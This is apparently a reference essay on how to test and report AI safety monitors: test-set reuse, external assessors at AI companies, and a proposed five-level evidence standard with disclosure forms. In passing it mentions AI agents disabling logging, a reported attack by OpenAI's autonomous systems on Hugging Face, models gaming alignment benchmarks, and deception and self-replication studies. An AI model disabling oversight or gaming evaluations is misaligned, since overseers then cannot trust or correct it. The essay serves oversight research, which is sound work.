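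The score on adversarial cases also depends on who wrote them and how. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, an AISI study, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how the testers produced the cases.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate the first time a developer uses it. But developers usually use the same set more than once, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out. After a disappointing score, they change the safeguard and test it again on the same cases.

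If the developer lists all k versions of a monitor before testing any, the damage is small. By a standard inequality, the chance that one measured rate is off by more than ε on n independent cases is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k versions, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

so the error grows like √(log k / n). With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one version and 7.3 points for a thousand.

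Error can grow much faster when later versions depend on earlier scores. Suppose each monitor decides what to flag by tossing a coin, so its true accuracy is 50%. The developer scores k of these monitors on the same n test cases, reverses the verdicts of those that scored below half, and combines all k into a final monitor by majority vote. Each monitor is then right slightly more than half the time on this test set, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final monitor's expected score is about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As long as k is small compared with n, the excess over 50% grows like √(k/n), although the final monitor's accuracy on new cases is still 50%.

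The table shows the expected scores when every monitor's true accuracy is 50%.

| Cases in the test set | Best of 30 | Vote among 30 | Best of 1,000 | Vote among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 83% | 85% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 57% | 62% | 61% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 52% | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 51% | 51% | 54% |

No sensible developer would build a monitor this way, but a developer who keeps every prompt change that raises the held-out score and drops every one that lowers it is doing a milder version of the same thing.

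### Getting more use out of a holdout

When each question depends on earlier answers, ordinary reuse of a test set requires its size to grow in proportion to the number of questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) presents a method that requires the size to grow only with the square root of that number. No computationally efficient method can do much better for arbitrary questions.

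Dwork and colleagues then proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer can study one set of cases freely, but can reach the held-out set only through a program that answers questions about it. It works as follows:

1. The developer submits a monitor, and the program scores it on both sets.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a little random noise.
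3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the score on the open set. A monitor that scores 91% on the open set and 90% on the held-out set gets the answer 91%, so the developer learns only that the score carries over.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added. A monitor that scores 97% and 88% might get the answer 87.4%. This uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
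5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the developer needs new cases.

This defeats the coin-tossing scheme. Most of the coin-tossing monitors score close to 50% on both sets, so the program returns their open-set scores, which contain almost no information about the held-out cases. If the developer combines the monitors that did well on the open set into a vote, the vote will score well on the open set but about 50% on the held-out set, and the program will return the held-out score.

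The program can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of failed checks stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. Questions whose answers carry over barely count toward that limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative that handles a wider range of hypotheses. But under either guarantee, 20 recordings can't support many questions. In Thresholdout, the noise has to hide any single case's influence, and with 20 recordings a single case moves the catch rate by five points.

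Blum and Hardt addressed the same problem for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise keeps the old score. A team that submits random guesses will usually see no change, so it can't tell which of them scored slightly above half. With k entries and n test examples, the error in the displayed best score grows roughly like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it rises only slowly as teams submit more entries.

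For a safety test, an even simpler rule may be enough, in which the developer is told only whether the monitor passed and the test ends at the first pass. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the earlier answers fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories of answers, which limits how closely the next monitor can fit the held-out cases. Under this rule, testing continues only while every answer is "fail", so there is only one possible history before each new test. The developer has therefore learned no more from those answers than someone who wrote down the whole list of versions in advance.

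Suppose such a test has 100 harmful recordings and a pass mark of 90. A monitor with a true catch rate of 70% has about a 1.6 in a million chance of passing. If the developer submits 30 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is at most 30 times as large, or about one in 21,000. With 20 recordings and a pass mark of 18, that chance was 66% for independent versions. The comparison assumes that the recordings are independent and that the developer never sees them. It also leaves out false alarms, which need a separate pass mark.

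### Less wear than researchers feared

By 2019, machine-learning researchers had spent years comparing models on the same test images from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which sorts small pictures into ten. This reuse gave them good reason to worry about their most popular tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each dataset by following the original instructions.

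When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on newly collected images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models kept nearly the same ranking, and improvements on the old images came with improvements at least as large on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting quirks of the old tests, the latest models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images that human labellers had agreed on more readily, the models did about two points better than on the original ImageNet test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

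Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions. During a competition, teams can repeatedly test their entries on one part of the held-out data, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on another part, which it uses only once. The two scores were usually close, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

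Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested that this is partly because ImageNet models, like the 30 billing monitors, tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score.

Later evidence is more mixed. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found no sign that years of reusing SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, had inflated models' scores on it. But the models' F1 scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on product reviews, while people did about as well as they had on Wikipedia passages. In this case, the change in source material mattered much more than reuse.

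Test questions can also end up in a language model's training data, even if nobody looks at a score. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little sign of overfitting. Selection by test score has also returned. Singh, Nan and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study.

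The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle don't apply to a showcase scenario with 20 recordings. The ImageNet test had 50,000 images, and with only 20 cases, random error at the same accuracy is 50 times as large. The billing recordings also all share one scenario, while ImageNet's images covered 1,000 categories. And the billing developer reads each missed recording, which reveals far more about the test than a score does, and then writes a new clue into the prompt.

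ImageNet researchers also mostly wanted to know which model was best, and the old test still identified it correctly. But a company installing a monitor needs to know how many attempts the monitor will miss. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 84%, missed attempts more than triple, even if the monitor is still better than other monitors.

### The passenger side

The effect of tuning a design to one test has been measured in cars. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating, "good".

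The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for the driver's side. In 2016 it reported that only one of them would have earned a good rating for the passenger side, and that the Toyota RAV4 would have earned a "poor". The second test was a mirror image of the first, a smaller change than moving from billing repairs to database repairs.

The driver's-side ratings were still correct about the driver's side, but a passenger would have been wrong to rely on them. When the institute began rating the passenger side in 2017, 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. These were a different kind of car from those tested earlier, so the two results don't measure how much any one design improved. But manufacturers did change designs once the institute rated that side.

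That benefited passengers, but it also meant the passenger side could no longer serve as a surprise test. Any held-out test will lose its surprise once developers learn about it. This matters less for cars, because a stronger frame protects people in many similar crashes and a car can't recognise a test. Changes to a monitor's prompt, however, can improve its results on a published scenario without improving them elsewhere.

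### Who holds the cases

A developer can set test cases aside in-house, but then the people who tune the monitor work beside the people who guard the cases. It is safer for an outside party to hold the cases. To run the test, either the developer gives that party the safeguard, which may reveal trade secrets, or the party sends the cases through the developer's system. The developer's servers then receive every case, so the outside party has to trust the developer's promise not to store or study them.

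Funding can also complicate who owns a test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

Because secret cases can leak, a holder should plan to replace them. It could, for example, collect 600 recordings and divide them at random into six batches of 100. The holder tests each new version of the monitor on a fresh batch, then releases that batch for developers to use. It can also run a finished monitor on an old batch and a fresh one. If the monitor catches about 90% of both, chance alone will usually keep the two rates within eight points of each other. If it does better on the old batch by more than that, this suggests that the old recordings leaked or that the monitor was tuned on them. But if the same people wrote all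 six batches in the same style, even a fresh batch will only test the monitor on cases similar to the old ones.

An outside holder of the test cases also has to test the whole system. GovAI found that Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough for outsiders to judge their monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flag before a reviewer sees it. If monitors flag 95% of attacks and the filters keep 80% of those flags, reviewers see 76% of the attacks.

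Some claims can't be tested with a set of cases. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators check whether monitors cover every place where a company uses its agents internally, and whether the monitors are trustworthy. Even a monitor that scores perfectly on test cases can't help with an agent that isn't connected to it.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders need to see inside the company to check such claims. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

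On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, and the AI research groups Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of the two arrangements differ considerably. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describe Anthropic's. The main sources on OpenAI's are *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

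| Assessor and company | Team and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
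| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have only provisionally agreed on the second, which would test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

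These terms are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and a contract excerpt required OpenAI's written approval. Assessors can now publish unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve Transluce's staff.

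The access still falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees show outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

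Even when evaluators get wider access, readers may be unable to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared within a month of the access announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up rival developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

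An outside assessor's test may not be held out either. If the assessor uses published scenarios or reruns the company's own, the safeguard may already be tuned to them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports. Transluce can run some of its own evaluations on the OpenAI models, so its pilot is a better check for such gaming than a review of OpenAI's tests alone.

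OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable when publication would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. But once OpenAI has changed a monitor in response to a missed attack, that attack is a development case. The assessor should report the problem as fixed only after testing the new version on attacks that OpenAI hasn't seen.

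## A proposed standard for safety demonstrations

An assessor who waits for new attacks before calling a problem fixed is matching the claim to the evidence. Developers could do the same in every safety demonstration. The standard below is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or laboratory has adopted it. It has five levels of evidence, each with a sentence that the developer may publish and a stronger one that it may not.

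Kaur similarly recommends working out what a test could establish before running it. She compares AI testing with early drug approval, when small trials with no observed harm counted as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to preregistered trials with enough patients to detect harm. In her account, a test supports a general claim only if it has enough cases, the cases resemble real use, and the system also succeeds on prompts outside the test. A demonstration on a showcase scenario usually meets none of these conditions.

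### Five levels of evidence

| Level | Minimum evidence | The developer may publish | The developer may not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Showcase | One genuine success on the case used to build the safeguard, with a full record | "After we adjusted it on this scenario, the safeguard caught this attempt." | "The safeguard works." |
| 2. Fresh runs | 20 harmful and 200 harmless new runs of the same scenario, made after the developer has frozen the safeguard and the scoring rule | "On new runs of this scenario, it caught X of 20 attempts and flagged Y of 200 harmless runs." | "It catches X% of attempts to disable oversight." |
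| 3. Unseen scenarios | 59 harmful scenarios drawn at random from a published description of the work covered, plus 300 harmless sessions drawn the same way | "Across this range of work, it caught X of 59 attempts of this kind and flagged Y of 300 harmless sessions." | "It catches misbehaving agents." |
| 4. Independent testers | Cases from people outside the development team, some of whom know how the safeguard works and try to beat it | "Testers with this much time and knowledge got past it in X of N attempts." | "It is secure against attack." |
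| 5. Monitored use | A stated period of real use, with planted harmful sessions and a human review of randomly chosen unflagged ones | "Over six months, it caught X of N planted attempts, and reviewers found Y misses in Z unflagged sessions." | "We have had no incidents, so it works." |

Every rate reported above the showcase level needs a 95% confidence interval. The minimum number of fresh runs is low because their main purpose is to expose scores that were largely luck, and 20 new attempts are often enough for that. If a monitor flags none of the 200 harmless runs, its false alarm rate on that scenario is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

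If a safeguard succeeds in all 59 unseen scenarios, run once each, the developer can be 95% confident that its average miss rate across that range of work is below 5%. One miss raises the bound to about 8%. To allow one miss and still claim 5%, the developer needs 93 scenarios and must choose that number beforehand. If the developer instead plans 59 and extends the test to 93 whenever there is one miss, a safeguard with a true miss rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing, up from 4.8% when the test stops at 59 and allows no misses.

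The scenarios also need to be drawn at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the developer thinks up 59 scenarios instead of sampling them from that wider population, the result describes only those 59.

The standard calls for a count of misses because a perfect score isn't always necessary. Suppose an unsafe system produces harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, one harmful answer in 520 prompts still favours the acceptable system by a factor of nearly seven, since the unsafe one would have produced about five. If the rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would favour the unsafe system by a factor of about 1.5.

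Independent testers should first try their methods on a deliberately weakened safeguard. If they can't beat the weakened version, their failure to beat the real one is poor evidence that it works. They should also report how they produced their test cases, because AISI's study of attack selection found that this choice can greatly change the measured miss rate.

In real use, a company doesn't know how many harmful sessions its monitor misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 agent sessions, the monitor flagged 90 of the 100 harmful ones and left 98,911 sessions unflagged. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of those and find nothing wrong. With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged sessions are harmful. That could still be about 296 sessions, which would put the catch rate at 23%. Planting harmful sessions gives a much more precise estimate, but only for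 the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

A result applies to one version of a safeguard on one version of a model. If the developer rewrites the prompt after the safeguard misses a case, that case becomes a showcase case, and the new version needs new tests. Developers may do the tests out of order. A company could run a monitor for a year without letting an outsider attack it, so it should list the tests it has done instead of reporting only the highest level it has reached.

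### What to disclose at every level

Each published sentence should come with these eight disclosures:

- How many versions and scenarios the developer tried, including abandoned ones, because the best of many scores is partly luck.
- What the developer changed and which result led to each change, because a case that prompted a change is no longer an independent test.
- Which runs the developer excluded and why, because people tend to look harder for faults in the runs that went badly.
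- The scoring rule and when the developer fixed it, because a rule written afterwards can turn misses into catches.
- The false alarm rate and the kinds of harmless case behind it, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.
- The cost to ordinary use, such as delays, blocked work and reviewers' time, because users may switch off a safeguard that gets in their way.
- Who chose the test cases and what they knew about earlier results, because a developer can choose cases it expects to pass.
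- The exact system, the way testers reached it and the number of runs per case, because all of these can change the score.

The last item matters even for simple question-and-answer tests. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety benchmarks to one OpenAI model, through the ChatGPT website and through the interface that programmers use. On each interface, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 responses in total. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and, on one benchmark, reversed which interface did better. In up to 21% of cases, repeating a prompt under the same conditions produced inconsistent answers. The study covers only one model and no monitors, but it is a good reason to test a safeguard in the product that people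 will use.

### The form for the billing monitor

The table shows how the billing developer might fill in the form, first for the original announcement and then for a registered test on fresh recordings. The details of both are invented.

| Disclosure | Original announcement | Test on fresh recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and scenarios tried | 30 versions, one scenario | One version, same scenario |
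| Changes and their causes | New prompt after each run, written to cover the misses | None |
| Excluded runs | None | One, because the agent's command failed; replaced before the monitor read it |
| Scoring rule | Any flag counts; written down after version 12 | A flag counts only if it comes before the logging stops; registered before recording |
| False alarms | Not measured | 2 of 200 harmless sessions |
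| Cost to ordinary use | Not measured | About ten minutes of review per flag |
| Who chose the cases | The developer | The developer, under the registered plan |
| System and runs | Exact versions of monitor and agent; one reading per recording | Same |
| Attempts caught | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

At first, the developer had only showcase evidence and could have written: "This monitor can catch a coding agent that disables logging during a billing repair. We tried 30 prompts on 20 recordings and kept the best, which caught 18. We haven't measured false alarms or tested it on new recordings." This is less impressive than a 90% catch rate, but it is accurate, and another team could use it to decide whether to try the prompt.

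After the second test, the developer should write: "On 20 new recordings of the same scenario, the monitor caught 14 (70%, 95% interval 46% to 88%), short of our registered target of 18. Our earlier figure of 90% came from the recordings we used to build it." A monitor with a true catch rate of 90% under this scoring rule would catch 14 or fewer only about once in 90 tests.

The developer shouldn't pool the two results and report 32 out of 40, or 80%, because the first 18 came from a search for the best score. It also shouldn't blame the whole drop on tuning, because the form shows that the scoring rule became stricter between the tests. Some of the original 18 flags may have come too late to count under the new rule, and rescoring the old recordings would show how many. The developer can then improve the prompt, but it needs to test the new version on another fresh set and should keep the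 result of 14 out of 20 in the record.

To test the monitor on unseen scenarios, the developer might sort the tasks its agents did last year into 400 kinds, pick 59 kinds at random, and build a case for each in which the agent disables logging. If the monitor caught all 59, the developer could write: "We are 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of attempts like these to disable logging, across the kinds of work our agents did last year."

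A monitor that misses one attempt in ten has only a 0.2% chance of catching all 59. It might catch 53, and the developer would then report 90%, with an interval of 79% to 96%. The original announcement gave the same percentage, but the new figure covers 400 kinds of work and comes from cases that weren't used in building the monitor. It still doesn't cover deleted backups, a successor to the agent, or an opponent who has studied the monitor.

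Having only 300 harmless sessions also limits the claim. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would take 167 hours to review at ten minutes each. The company can easily lower the 1% bound by running the monitor on more of its ordinary sessions.

### What existing guidance asks for

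*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest official match for the disclosure list. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes in ten places, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of data and report results on another. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in getting a model to show its full ability.

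The Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. The billing developer, with 20 recordings, would have four to six for the final test. Even if the monitor caught all six, it could still miss up to 39% of such attempts. The Network adds that the number of items in each set usually matters more than the percentages, and a developer with only 20 recordings would do better to make new ones.

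*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), has a shorter list of five points: the purpose of the evaluation, its methods, the system's configuration, uncertainty and limitations, and selective disclosure of sensitive details. The table compares both documents with the proposed disclosures.

| Proposed disclosure | The Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and scenarios tried | Yes for settings, including discarded ones | Only through a general call to document methods |
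| Changes and their causes | Yes, with the effect of each change | Only through the same general call |
| Excluded runs | Not by name, but evaluators should keep full logs | Not by name |
| Scoring rule and when fixed | Yes for the rule; treats preregistration as best practice | The rule, but not the date |
| False alarms | Mentions precision only as a possible business goal | Not by name |
| Cost to ordinary use | No | No |
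| Who chose the cases | Partly, through reasons for choosing benchmarks and dividing items | Not by name |
| System and runs | Yes | Yes for the system's configuration |

The Network's guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to misbehave, and says that tests of agents raise further problems. Separate test data matter at least as much for safeguards, because tuning that inflates a safeguard's score makes a model look safer than it is, whereas tuning that inflates a dangerous capability score makes it look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary caution.

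The same document describes one requirement in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides companies on complying with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means results carry over from the test to real conditions. Developers try to establish this with unseen scenarios, independent testers and monitored use. Internal validity depends partly on sound scoring and exclusions, and reproducibility on a record of the exact system and settings.

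In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network built its document on this draft. Comments closed in March, but NIST's list of updates, whose latest entry is from November, shows no final version. That entry is another draft, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. Comments on it are open until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use.

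These drafts concern measurement in general. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more relevant to safeguards on agents. It advises organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to have people and AI systems attack their control measures before deployment. One of its ten voluntary practices is to validate and secure monitors. It also defines a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies could usefully report near-misses from monitored use, because serious incidents there may be too rare to count.

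Researchers have also produced checklists, such as *BetterBench* (2024), which assessed existing AI benchmarks and set out best practices for them. Such checklists improve the test itself, but they don't stop a developer from trying 30 monitors on an excellent benchmark and reporting only the best.

### Objections

Small teams may find the standard expensive. The disclosures take little work if the team keeps a log from the start, and at a dollar a run, the 220 fresh runs would cost $220. Unseen scenarios need more labour. If each takes two hours to build, 59 will take about three working weeks. Independent testers and monitored use cost more still, and a team without customers has no use to monitor. The objection is partly right, because a large company with a mediocre safeguard could reach a higher level than a small team with a good one. Readers should therefore compare the measured rates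 as well as the levels. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For safeguards, they could sensibly start by reporting the number of versions tried and the excluded runs, which takes almost no extra work.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with disclosure. Publishing the test cases would spoil them, and attackers could learn from a full history of changes what the monitor used to miss and may still miss. Under ISED's list, evaluators may withhold such details. A developer can publish the number of changes, the rule for drawing scenarios and a hash of the cases, and show the rest to an outside assessor.

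Government can also hold the data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* describes a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers can't see. The programme's first three uses, though, are quantum dots, genomics and video events. With either arrangement, readers can't judge whether the secret cases are realistic or hard. The holder could help by releasing a random tenth of them after each test.

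Realistic scenarios may not exist for the worst dangers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured the property, covered its full scope and reflected real conditions (external validity). No study achieved high external validity. The researchers argue that this may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties, because the test itself would be too dangerous. The ratings involve judgement and the evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, but this explanation isn't specific to those models.

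This objection is correct, and it limits the standard most where a failure would do the most harm. Nobody has a list of real attempts by AI systems to escape human control, so a developer can't draw 59 cases from one. Monitored use can't supply the missing evidence either, since Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from. The developer can test its safeguard on milder substitutes and say that they are substitutes. It then needs other kinds of evidence, such as evidence of limits on what the AI can reach if the monitor fails.

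Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators that a uniform threshold of evidence is not neutral, because dangers with complicated causes tend to look less well established than simple ones. The same could happen with these five levels. A safeguard against chatbot insults could reach monitored use within months, while one against sabotage by an AI might stay at the showcase level for years. Because the level describes only the evidence for the safeguard, a regulator who used it to rank dangers would neglect the worst ones.

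The standard could also discourage people from publishing early results. It allows them at the showcase level, and it doesn't apply to demonstrations that a failure can happen, which need only one genuine instance. Still, a researcher may hesitate to publish under a label that sounds like a poor grade, especially if rivals ignore the standard and announce 90%. Journals and conferences could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same form from everyone, but some promising ideas would probably still appear later than they do now.

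The standard is most likely to fail by becoming a box-ticking exercise. A developer could describe its range of work so narrowly that every scenario drawn from it is easy, hire undemanding testers and still fill in every line truthfully. Developers will have more reason to do this if customers or regulators reward a high level, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that the insurers' institute tested. A form also needs enforcement, since most of the preregistered psychology papers that Claesen and colleagues checked departed from their plans without fully saying so.

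Someone outside the company therefore needs the authority to check a random sample of forms against the logs, and to object when a form's described range of work leaves out work the safeguard will face. This would catch false entries and some descriptions that are too narrow, but not every weak test.

The standard needs testing too. Researchers could show some readers the original billing announcement and others the showcase wording, then ask both groups how many of 20 new recordings the monitor would catch. If both groups guess 18, the wording hasn't helped. Regulators could later compare each safeguard's results on unseen scenarios with its results in monitored use. If safeguards that score well on unseen scenarios often go on to do poorly in monitored use, the minimum numbers or the rules for drawing scenarios should change.
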